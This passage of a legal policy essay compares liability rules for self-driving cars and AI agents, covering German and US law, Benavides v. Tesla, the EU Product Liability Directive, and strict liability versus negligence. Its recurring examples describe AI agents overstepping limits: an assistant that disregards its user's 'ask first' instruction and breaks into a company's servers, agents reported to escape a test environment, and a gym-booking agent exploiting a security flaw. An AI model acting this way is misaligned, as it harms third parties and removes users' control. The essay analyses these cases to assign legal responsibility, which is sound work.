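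### Germany and the American states

German law had less need to move liability, because it already made a vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, liable without fault for injuries the vehicle causes. Under 2017 amendments to the Road Traffic Act, a person who switches on an automated driving function remains the legal driver even while the system steers. The driver may turn away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals or when circumstances make the need obvious. British law would relieve the user-in-charge of responsibility until a demand to take over had been made and had expired, so a German driver who misses an obvious problem is in a worse legal position than a British one would be.

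Since 2021 German law has also allowed vehicles with no driver in approved areas. They need a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. The keeper remains liable throughout, so a victim can usually claim without finding out who was in control. The ceiling on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries doubles, from €5 million to €10 million, when an automated function caused the harm.

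Several American states instead rewrote the definition of a driver. Florida deems an engaged automated driving system to be the vehicle's operator, but this doesn't settle who pays for harm, and it comes close to blaming software, which has no assets. A 2017 Texas law named the owner of the driving system, who may at least be able to pay damages, but only for deciding whether the vehicle complied with traffic law. Neither rule helps with driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, such as the one that led to a $243 million verdict in Florida.

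### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, which meant that it steered and controlled the speed but the driver had to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the car was doing about 62 mph when it passed a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

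A simple control rule would hold McGee alone responsible. He was driving, was supposed to be watching, and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla. Tesla also blamed the driver, a strategy that had worked before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a third-party victim.

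The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked geofencing that would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera that could have checked that he was paying attention, and automatic braking that could have responded to hazards outside the car's lane. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible.

The jury put compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at about $129 million. Tesla's third came to roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant, against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee's share was the remaining $86 million or so of the compensatory damages, which few drivers could pay.

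In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That would cap the punitive damages at about $128 million and reduce the total to around $170 million. In August, the Chamber's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending.

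In its brief, the Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding others. It warns that braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars stop for phantom threats and cause rear-end collisions. That is a reasonable objection to the braking feature but a weak one to geofencing, which would only have kept Autopilot off on a road with cross traffic. Britain's Act requires every authorisation to specify where a self-driving feature may operate.

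The jury was applying product liability, not a rule about control, but its division of fault is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one party has control at a time. McGee controlled the car from moment to moment, while Tesla had decided years earlier where Autopilot would switch on and how closely it would check the driver. Both decisions contributed to the crash. A rule that based liability only on control at the moment of harm would leave out Tesla's part in it.

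William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, have proposed a liability rule for shared driving, a situation they call the "awkward middle". They would hold the "computer driver" to the standard of care the law expects of a human driver, and make the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. A victim could then ask whether a careful person would have driven through the stop sign, without having to find the flaw in the software. When the system hands control back, the human would become responsible only after having a fair chance to take over. A manufacturer that relied on a human supervisor without effectively checking that the supervisor was paying attention would keep some of the responsibility. Under this rule, the missing camera in McGee's car would probably have counted against Tesla directly.

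### From cars to software agents

The fullest proposal to apply the vehicle model to software is *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by the European think tank Interface, published with the Ada Lovelace Institute. It sorts agents into five levels based on the range of their functions, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how freely the agent can use external tools and websites. At the lowest levels, an agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mostly liable. At Level 5, it pursues open-ended goals with little human intervention, and liability falls more heavily on developers.

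Interface would use the levels to help courts decide what reasonable care requires of each party. A user who can approve every step should take more care over the steps than one who can only start and stop the agent. Strict liability might suit Level 5 agents, and Level 4 agents if they lack checks such as limits on the sites they can visit or required approval for transactions. Because a victim can rarely tell which upstream company made the decisive choice, Interface would often hold the developers jointly responsible. It also suggests compulsory insurance modelled on the British scheme.

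The brief somewhat oversimplifies the British law it borrows from. It says both Acts classify vehicles by levels of autonomy, but each sets a single threshold, which is whether anyone needs to monitor the vehicle. It also says manufacturers are directly liable for driving offences, whereas the 2024 Act removes the user's liability for those offences and leaves the company to face regulators. British law therefore better supports shifting accountability at a single threshold than shifting it gradually as autonomy increases.

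A scale also creates disputes about who is responsible at its middle levels. In the summary of Interface's brief, responsibility starts to shift towards developers at Level 3, but in the main text it stays with the user at that level. The difference affects many products, because the brief places agents that ask for approval of financial transactions at Level 3 or 4.

Interface expects developers to add such approval stages to reduce their liability, and sees this as one of the proposal's merits. It could be, but a developer could also add a box that users click without reading, which would move its product down a level and leave the users liable for whatever they had clicked. The level would then reflect who had formal control, even if nobody had actual control. Agents are also difficult to classify because, as Interface acknowledges, realistic measures of autonomy remain an open research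 problem.

The brief is more careful about the opposite danger. If less control always meant less liability, people could deploy highly autonomous agents believing they would never be liable. The Australian gym member may be an example. He had not approved removing a stranger from the waiting list, so a pure control rule would clear him, even if he already knew that the agent had exploited a security flaw to make his first booking. Interface would keep users responsible for taking care when they choose an agent and decide to deploy it. That seems right, but it makes liability depend on carelessness as well as control.

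### Domain, approval and handover

The vehicle scheme's transfer of responsibility is workable because a car has a defined domain, an authority tests it before release, and a signal marks each transfer of control.

The domain is the hardest part of the vehicle model to reproduce for software agents. British guidance gives a list of streets, or "not in snow", as examples of limits on where or when a vehicle may drive itself. A software agent's domain consists largely of its permissions, which can change during a task. The user may grant access to another folder, or the agent may install a new tool or come across a password. Alice's assistant started with permission to read one document and ended up inside Z's servers, and this extension of its own domain was itself the harm. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue that policies for autonomous vehicles are similarly insufficient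 for robots that work across wider domains. The vehicle model fits better where engineers can enclose the agent, such as one that processes invoices inside a single accounting system with no route out.

No public authority approves agents before release. The British user-in-charge can reasonably stop watching because officials will have tested the car against the standard of a careful driver, whereas Alice has only Company Y's description of its product. Interface concludes that users of agents must choose more carefully than users of authorised cars, though it is not obvious how an ordinary consumer would judge whether an assistant is likely to break into a server.

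Handover ought to be easier for software. A car travelling at speed must go on driving safely while its user prepares to take over, but most agents can simply stop and wait. If Alice's assistant had sent her a message at midnight and done nothing until she woke, she would have lost a place in a class. A statute could require a recorded request, a reasonable time to reply, and inaction as the default. (An agent trading shares or running a power station would need something closer to the car's rule.)

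The difficulty is making sure the request comes. British regulators can require a car's equipment to make the request and test whether it does. Alice's assistant classified the break-in as something to ask about but didn't ask. Software outside the model could block certain actions until the user approves them. This works well for payments, which are easy to recognise, but it might miss a break-in made up of ordinary-looking clicks and commands.

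### Who was in control at midnight

Under the British rule for a user-in-charge, responsibility returns to the person only after the system has asked them to take over and the time to respond has run out. Alice's assistant never asked her to take over, so by analogy she is not responsible. The control view is more convincing here than the strict version of the tool view, which would have held her liable for everything.

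It leads to that answer only if a court looks at the action rather than the product. Because Alice's assistant was supposed to seek approval for purchases, Interface would place it at Level 3 or 4. At Level 3, the brief's main text leaves liability with the user, even though Alice had no control over the break-in.

Once Alice is excused, the companies should bear the loss, but no one at any of them was controlling the assistant at midnight either. Company Y had assembled the assistant and could have restricted what it could reach. The model developer had trained the model that decided to go ahead. A British-style register would already have named one of them, probably Y, and Interface's joint responsibility would let Z collect from either. Without such a law, Z would have to prove which company's control mattered. Widen and Koopman's test would at least make the wrong easy to identify, because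 a careful human assistant would not have broken into a server to book a class.

Copying the insurance scheme would not be enough to compensate the victims. The 2018 Act covers death, personal injury and damage to property. Z and its customers suffered financial losses, so an insurer would probably owe them nothing unless legislators widened the definition of damage.

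## The view that the maker should pay without proof of fault

Under strict liability, Z would have less to prove about which company's control over Alice's assistant mattered. The maker would compensate the victim and could argue with its suppliers afterwards about sharing the cost. Self-correction matters here mainly as a reason for adopting the rule, because the more freely an agent chooses how to reach a goal, the harder it is for a victim to find a human mistake behind what it did.

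### The case for strict liability

The break-in at Z's servers might have come from training that rewarded persistence, from a harness that let the model run any command, or from something in Alice's prompt. An expert can read conventional code, given time, money and access, but some members of IMDA's group considered it nearly impossible to pinpoint what went wrong in a trained model. A claimant would have to show that the training examples were too few, too uniform or wrongly labelled, and nobody can say how many are enough to train a model properly. Others replied that courts had coped with difficult evidence before.

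The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, adds that a few developers make the relevant choices inside their laboratories, where outsiders cannot see them. Strict liability would leave the argument about causes to the companies, which hold the records. The victim would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss and, in most versions, that it was defective.

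Developers also profit from selling autonomy. Desai argues in *'Strict liability'* that the rule would shift risk from the public to the companies trying to make money from AI. Unlike a victim of identity theft, a company can spread that risk among its customers. If an assistant with a million subscribers causes $10 million of harm a year, the maker can cover it by charging each subscriber $10 more a year. The argument is weaker when the victim is a large business such as a cloud provider, which can insure itself.

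The remaining argument concerns harm that occurs even when everyone takes care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. If care cannot eliminate that risk, some victims will bear their own losses even when courts apply negligence perfectly. Strict liability makes those losses part of the maker's cost of selling the agent.

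### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces the 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Victims will sue under those national laws. If a state misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

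The Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Company Y would therefore be the manufacturer of Alice's assistant. The model developer could also be liable if its model was a defective component that made the assistant defective, and the victim could then collect full compensation from either. An organisation that only uses someone else's agent is normally not liable under the Directive, though it may be if it imported the product or substantially modified it.

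A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The expectation is that of the public at large, so it does not depend on what Alice happened to believe. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the manufacturer presented the product, its design and its instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use, and the needs of the people it is meant for
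- the effect of other products likely to be used with it
- any ability to go on learning after release
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- any recall or similar intervention
- for a product meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so

A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

This test suits a closed-loop agent fairly well, because a court does not need to know why an errand assistant broke into servers to decide that it should not have. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although national courts will be able to order disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presume what the claimant cannot prove.

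The test still leaves room for argument about how much safety people may expect from a technology known to be unpredictable. Y might point to its warning that the agent could take unexpected actions. But the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer also cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

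Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that the product probably wasn't defective when they released it, though there are exceptions for software they still control. They can also show that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. A component maker can show that the fault lay in the design of the whole product. A model developer might use this defence against Y, arguing that the model was sound and the harness gave it too much access.

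The development risks defence is likely to be the most important one for AI companies. A manufacturer escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is objective, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. Developers may argue that no available test would have exposed a tendency to break into servers, but that argument became harder to make once OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. The Directive lets member states withhold the defence in certain circumstances, so a victim's chances of compensation may depend on the country.

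### Losses that are only financial

The Directive provides compensation only to people, not companies, and only for three kinds of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the product itself and property used exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It also covers financial losses that result from such damage, such as wages lost because of an injury. Purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability, according to the recitals.

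Under the Directive, a family can claim the cost of restoring photographs if an agent tidying their computer destroys the only copies, but they can claim nothing if the agent sends their savings to a fraudster. Most of the expensive mistakes an assistant could make while booking, buying and paying are of this second kind. The recitals also distinguish the destruction of data from a data leak, for which victims may have a separate claim under data-protection law.

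Europe has brought AI agents under its strict-liability law but left out much of the harm that software-only agents are likely to do. The law excludes purely financial losses because a single error can cause them for an enormous number of people, and courts in many countries have long limited claims for them. But those limits developed mostly around physical accidents, where financial loss was usually a side effect, whereas it may be the only harm a payments agent causes.

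### American product liability

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, treats a design as defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Courts weigh the harm the alternative would have prevented against its cost and any loss of usefulness. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* proposed such an alternative when they argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads.

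For Alice's assistant, the alternative design might be a harness that blocked unfamiliar system commands until she approved them. The court would ask how many break-ins this would prevent and how many useful errands it would interrupt. That is close to asking whether Y designed the agent carelessly, which is why much of American "strict" liability for design is not fully strict. California has another test that helps claimants more. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

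Another rule, called the malfunction doctrine, lets a claimant bring a claim without proving a specific defect. If a new car's brakes fail on the drive home from the showroom, a jury may infer that they were defective, because such accidents ordinarily result from a defect and nothing else explains this one. The doctrine looks well suited to opaque software, and the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would write a similar inference into federal law. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would also allow a claim where the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but does not expressly define that term.

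The inference is harder to draw for an agent that corrects itself. An agent that gets round an obstacle may be doing what its maker trained it to do, whereas brakes that fail have plainly stopped working. Juries also have far less experience of why agents break into servers than of what usually makes brakes fail. A claimant would do better to define the malfunction as the agent's failure to follow its instructions. In Alice's case, the malfunction would be that her agent didn't ask first when she had told it to.

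All this assumes that software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work might be. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that more recently, in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product-liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. The case for treating an agent as a product is stronger than it is for a chatbot, because the complaint is about what the agent did to someone's servers rather than the ideas in its answers.

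Legislators could settle the question by statute. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would classify the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. To judge whether an AI model was defective, courts would consider its control mechanisms, its security and its testing before release. According to the institute's summary, the bill would void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto other businesses.

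The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability nationally. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, the Act's definition of a deployer includes anyone who operates a system for "personal or commercial use". Alice would therefore be a deployer, though IMDA's group decided not to call her one. But according to the committee's shorter summary, deployers take on the developer's responsibility only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it, and Alice did neither.

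American tort law, like the European Directive, generally does not cover purely financial loss. A March 2026 Senate draft would change that for AI by covering financial harm and damage to reputation as well as injury and property damage, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

### The CLAIM Act and Weil's proposal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He thinks existing liability laws are enough. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that legal experts were doubtful, partly because few precedents establish who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer must be.

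On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties in particular to sue. The case for liability without fault is strongest for third parties, since they neither chose the agent nor agreed to its terms.

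A rival proposal shows how much the reference to reasonable care matters. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Their bill is aimed at what Alice's assistant did, but in Stanciuc's account, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A developer whose reasonable limits failed could therefore escape liability under the senators' bill but not under Trahan's.

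Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is among the leading advocates of strict liability for AI developers. He warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main American hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent, and nobody in Alice's case had that intent.

Weil's 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Weil argues that negligence cases tend to depend on whether the defendant omitted a specific precaution. A court may find that a developer skipped a standard test, but it is unlikely to decide that the developer should not have released the system at all while nobody knew how to make such systems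 reliably safe. Strict liability would cover the risk that remains after the developer takes every known precaution. Weil would also allow punitive damages when an accident reveals a risk of far worse harm, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the company or leave no courts to sue it in.

Even strict liability needs a trigger. If Alice's agent had only booked the last place in the class, the next person would have lost out, but few people would say the developer should pay for that. The Directive's trigger is a defect, and Weil's paper uses the danger of the activity. A legislature could instead ask whether the agent's act would have been a wrong if a person had committed it, much as Widen and Koopman would judge a computer driver. The developer would then be liable for the break-in but not for the booking. This test would also suit a system that chooses its own methods, since the court would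 judge the chosen method rather than the code or training behind it.

### Reservoirs and explosives

The older law on dangerous activities seems to offer a model for liability without proof of fault. Some members of IMDA's group thought the escaping water in *Rylands v Fletcher* was a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous things. Singapore's courts have applied the *Rylands* rule to hot works, such as welding.

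The analogy fits OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a test environment, better than Alice's assistant, which Y had not confined and had sold to the public to act on other people's websites. The English rule also protects interests in land, so it is a poor basis for a claim over lost business or stolen identities. Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994, so the stranger whom the gym agent removed from the waiting list could not have used it.

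American law has a broader test. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate. Porcaro cites a report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that even a leading developer may not know what its agents are doing.

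Porcaro's evidence supports the part of the test about reasonable care. The other parts are harder to meet because the harm at Hugging Face was not physical and personal assistants are fast becoming an ordinary consumer product. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, yet American courts judge drivers by negligence, partly because nearly everyone drives. A court could distinguish training frontier models, which only a few companies do, from using the assistants built on them. That distinction would suit Weil's proposal, but it would make the model developer liable even when Y made the mistake.

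The Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability has a narrower scope. It would apply the rule for ultra-hazardous activities only to developers of the most powerful systems, and only when those systems cause catastrophic harm. This limit makes the comparison with explosives more convincing and excludes nearly everything agents have done so far.

### Unlimited exposure

Companies object that they cannot price or insure a liability with no clear limit. A defective toaster can burn down a house, but one AI agent can leak every document on a provider's servers, and thousands of copies may make the same mistake on the same day. Some of IMDA's members feared that open-ended liability would keep firms out of certain markets.

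Supporters can reply that the losses occur under either rule, and that a negligence rule only leaves victims to bear more of them. If nobody will insure an agent against the harm it does to strangers, that may be a reason not to sell it yet. This reply is persuasive for frontier developers with large revenues, but less so for a small system provider that could go bankrupt after one incident and leave the victims with an unpaid judgment.

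A cap on the maker's liability would make it easier to insure. Suppose a leak costs 200,000 people $500 each, or $100 million. With a cap of $20 million, each person would recover $100. The 1985 directive let member states set a limit of no less than €70 million on liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, but the new directive drops that option. IMDA's group also mentioned limiting liability by proximity, measured in "hops". Z is presumably one hop from Alice's assistant, and the people whose identities thieves stole are at least two hops away.

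Legislators could instead confine strict liability to high-risk uses. That rule would cover an agent that controls a power station, but not Alice's, because booking a class is a very low-risk use. The danger came from what her agent did when the booking stalled. Since a closed-loop agent can take high-risk actions while doing a low-risk errand, a rule based on intended use may miss the cases where strict liability is most needed.

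Limiting the rule to products sold to consumers would be simpler. Consumers, unlike businesses, usually cannot negotiate over risk. But the rule would have to cover anyone those products harm, including businesses, because a cloud provider harmed by a consumer's assistant had no chance to negotiate either. Another option is to keep liability based on fault but presume the company was at fault until it proves otherwise.

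### Careless users and careful makers

If the maker always pays, users have less reason to be careful. The Australian gym member may have had fair warning, and it seems wrong for the developer to bear the whole cost of what his agent did. The developer could compensate the stranger and then recover a share from the user, as a British insurer may recover from an owner who ignored a critical update. The stranger would not need to wait for the developer and the user to settle their shares. When the careless person is also the victim, the Directive lets courts reduce the compensation.

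A similar arrangement partly addresses the complaint that strict liability treats careful and careless makers identically. IMDA's group considered making a defined set of companies liable together, then dividing the liability according to each company's responsibility and control. A model developer that had tested thoroughly could then pay less than a system provider that had not. Because the proceedings to decide each share could be long and technical, the group discussed naming one company to pay first, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the harm.

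A careful company that has nobody to share the loss with still has to pay all of it. Some of IMDA's members did not think this unfair, because the company released its agent knowing that agents are unpredictable. Careful makers should also cause fewer accidents, and so pay less over time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which companies receive immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity rewards care more directly, but it leaves victims to bear their own losses unless they can get compensation from another source.

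### Open-weight models

The objection is strongest for developers who release their models for anyone to download. They cannot monitor the copies, withdraw them or charge each user a few dollars towards future claims. Strict liability might end open releases, or leave them to companies outside the courts' jurisdiction.

The Future of Life Institute would still hold developers responsible for open releases. Developers choose to give up the power to correct a model later, and the victim has no say in that choice. The institute's product-liability bill makes an exception when a third party alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". Much would depend on the meaning of "unforeseeably", because developers know that some people will remove safeguards.

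The Directive instead exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds the software into a commercial product is liable for that product. Charging for the software counts as commercial activity, and so does taking users' personal data in return, unless the data is used only to improve security or compatibility. This protects volunteers and still gives most victims a manufacturer to sue. But a victim may have none if a private individual downloads a free agent and runs it at home.

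### The bill for the break-in

Under a rule like the CLAIM Act, Z and the people whose data leaked would have a better chance of compensation than under any view so far. They would not need to show what Y or the model developer should have done differently. Alice would owe nothing unless one of the companies proved that she had been careless. The victims might still have to establish which company counted as the developer, but if both counted, the victims could sue both and leave the companies to divide the loss.

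Existing strict-liability law would give them much less. A court applying the Directive could easily find the assistant defective. But Z is a company, and its customers suffered a leak followed by financial loss, so neither would have a claim unless the break-in had also destroyed or corrupted private data. American product liability law probably wouldn't cover their losses either, for a similar reason. The model bill on catastrophes would not apply, and English judges would be unlikely to extend *Rylands* to a server.

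## The view that each party should answer for its own carelessness

Z would recover little or nothing under existing strict-liability law, so its lawyers would probably begin with negligence. Supporters of negligence think that is the right place to begin. In their view, the law needs no special rule for agents that correct themselves, because the standard of reasonable care already depends on what each party could control. As an agent becomes more autonomous, the precautions that its developer, deployer and user can take change, and so do their responsibilities.

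Most of IMDA's group thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases involving agents, with some adaptation, though they expected claimants to struggle in practice. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so he does not seem to think negligence is enough on its own.

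### How care follows control

When an assistant drafts emails and the user has to approve each one, a careful user reads each draft first. If the assistant sends the emails by itself, the user exercises care mainly by deciding beforehand which account to connect, whom the assistant may write to, and the like. The developer then has more to do, because its tests and limits have to replace the user's review. This shift follows from negligence law without a rule about autonomy.

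IMDA's group generally held that a party falls short if it puts too few safeguards on the things it controls. For a deployer, those things include the choice of task. A company that lets an agent delete invoices it only needs to read may be careless even if the model is excellent. The group suggested that control might shift towards the model developer when agents are built on the most advanced models, but left this for further study.

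It is harder to say how much care is enough. The more autonomy an agent has, the more its developer relies on general goals and limits and leaves the details to the system. After an accident, a claimant can always argue that the developer should have specified more, and the group could not say where the threshold lay. A flexible standard can adapt to new products, but companies may not learn what it requires until someone has suffered a loss and a court has ruled on it.

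### Whether anyone owed Z a duty

Z must first show that the defendant owed it a duty of care. In Singapore, this depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship between the parties was close enough (proximity), and whether policy reasons weigh against a duty. IMDA's group generally agreed that each party could foresee that its carelessness might damage Z and others. Proximity was more difficult because Company Y had no dealings with Z, and if it owed Z a duty, it might owe one to everyone whose systems the assistant could reach.

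One answer was that companies build these products for large-scale use and already have to keep them secure. Some members also argued that control creates proximity, because a company that decides how and where an agent operates ought to have its potential victims in mind. This seems right, since drivers owe a duty to cyclists they have never met. But an agent can reach servers anywhere, so it can harm far more people than a driver, who can injure only those nearby. A court might limit the duty to those whose systems the agent acts on and those whose data the systems hold, which would cover Z and its customers.

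Singapore's courts apply the same negligence test to financial loss as to other kinds of damage. English courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, so Z would have a harder case in England.

### What each party controlled

If there was a duty, a court must ask what each party should have done. IMDA's group began with what each party controlled and worked out which precautions that party could have taken against a break-in.

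The model developer chose the training data, trained the model and tested its safety. Reasonable care could have included training the model to follow users' instructions and building in barriers against illegal or harmful acts. It could also have included telling Y about the model's remaining weaknesses, such as how often it fails to ask for confirmation, so that Y could design around them.

Members disagreed about how far the model developer's responsibility extends. Some would limit it to general risks, such as invented facts, data leaks and manipulation by hostile prompts, because a developer cannot anticipate every use. Others replied that the developer has the most control over the model and should build in strong protections for everyone downstream. The disagreement may not matter much in Alice's case, because a tendency to break into computers is a general risk by any sensible definition,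 and the developer can test for it without knowing about fitness classes.

The tool provider supplied the software that turned the model's choices into clicks. The tool worked correctly and nobody used it without authorisation, so the group asked only whether the provider should have added safeguards. For example, if the agent had used a known harmful website for the break-in, the provider might have been expected to block that site. Otherwise the provider has a strong defence, because judging the purpose of every click would require it to build something close to a second agent.

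Y, the system provider, chose the model and tools, wrote the assistant's standing instructions and decided what it could do without approval. The group thought reasonable care could have included testing whether the assistant followed instructions and whether it tended to take illegal or unsafe actions, then adding safeguards if the results were poor. Y should also have given users a working way to supervise the assistant.

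Those tests would probably decide whether the claim against Y succeeds. "Ask me first" is an obvious instruction for a user to give, and users are asleep for a third of the day, so Y had good reason to test what the assistant did when nobody answered. If it went ahead in one test out of twenty and Y still released it, a court could easily find Y careless. Releasing it after one failure in 100,000 tests would be much harder to criticise.

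Alice controlled the prompt, the data she shared and any approvals the assistant requested. For an assistant sold to the general public, the group proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Separate standards for every level of skill seemed unwieldy, but courts could still vary the standard somewhat, as they already do for executive and non-executive directors. A security engineer who gave the same assistant access to an employer's servers might have to take more care than Alice. The group did not settle how much monitoring to expect of a user. Alice otherwise did well, since she set a payment limit and repeated her instruction with every task.

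Z is a claimant, but if it was careless, a court could reduce its compensation, and the people whose data leaked could sue it as well. Z had taken the security measures standard in its industry. The group asked whether companies whose systems are used by agents should also take measures specifically against agents, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out. The answer might depend on whether Z knew of such visits or wanted them, and companies may be expected to do more as agents become common. But whether Z used a CAPTCHA seems a poor test of its care, because a CAPTCHA would turn away agents that customers had legitimately sent and might not stop one that was prepared to break in.

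The people whose data leaked controlled only where they kept their documents. Nobody could reasonably call that careless.

### Carelessness that made no difference

A careless party is liable only if its carelessness caused the loss, which helps Alice. A court might think she should have worded her instruction better, but the assistant appears from the trace to have recognised the instruction and set it aside. As IMDA notes, it would probably have ignored a better-worded one too.

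The claim against the companies is more complicated because training, system design and the prompt all contributed to what the assistant did, but Z may still succeed. If either better training or a block in Y's harness would have prevented the break-in, both omissions caused it and a court can divide the loss. Causation is harder to prove when the omitted precaution might not have worked. If Y skipped a test that had a 40 per cent chance of revealing the problem, Z would normally lose, because it must show that the test would more likely than not have prevented the harm.

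Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares such problems with medical negligence cases in which nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have cured the patient. He argues that courts could extend their solutions in those cases to AI. Some American states compensate patients for losing a chance of recovery, and a similar rule might give Z 40 per cent of its loss. English courts have generally refused to compensate even patients for a lost chance of recovery.

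### Warnings, disclaimers and contracts

Y warns that the assistant might take unexpected actions. A good warning can be part of taking reasonable care because it lets other people protect themselves. Y also states that users remain responsible, which is a disclaimer meant to shift the loss to them.

Y's warning was not much use. Alice already knew to tell the assistant to ask first, and the phrase "unexpected actions" gave her no further precaution to take. IMDA's group recognised that the makers of general-purpose agents find it hard to decide which risks to name. But Y could have told users how often the assistant had failed to ask for approval during testing. Even a non-technical user could understand that figure and use it to decide whether to give the assistant a credit card.

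The group was divided about the disclaimer. It might show that Y owed Alice no duty, or a narrower one, and it would at least make clear who was responsible for what. But members asked whether there was a point at which warning of a bad outcome should no longer free a company from responsibility for it. The group's interim view was that companies should describe an agent's limits in language users understand, and should not exaggerate its reliability while relying on sweeping disclaimers.

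Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act already prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A term excluding liability for other losses caused by its negligence must be reasonable, as must a term that makes a consumer reimburse the business for claims. This could matter to Alice, because Y might read "users remain responsible" as a promise to repay whatever Y has to pay Z.

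Contracts work better between businesses that can negotiate. IMDA gives the example of a company whose AI agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, and a supplier that accepts this knows the risk and can charge for it.

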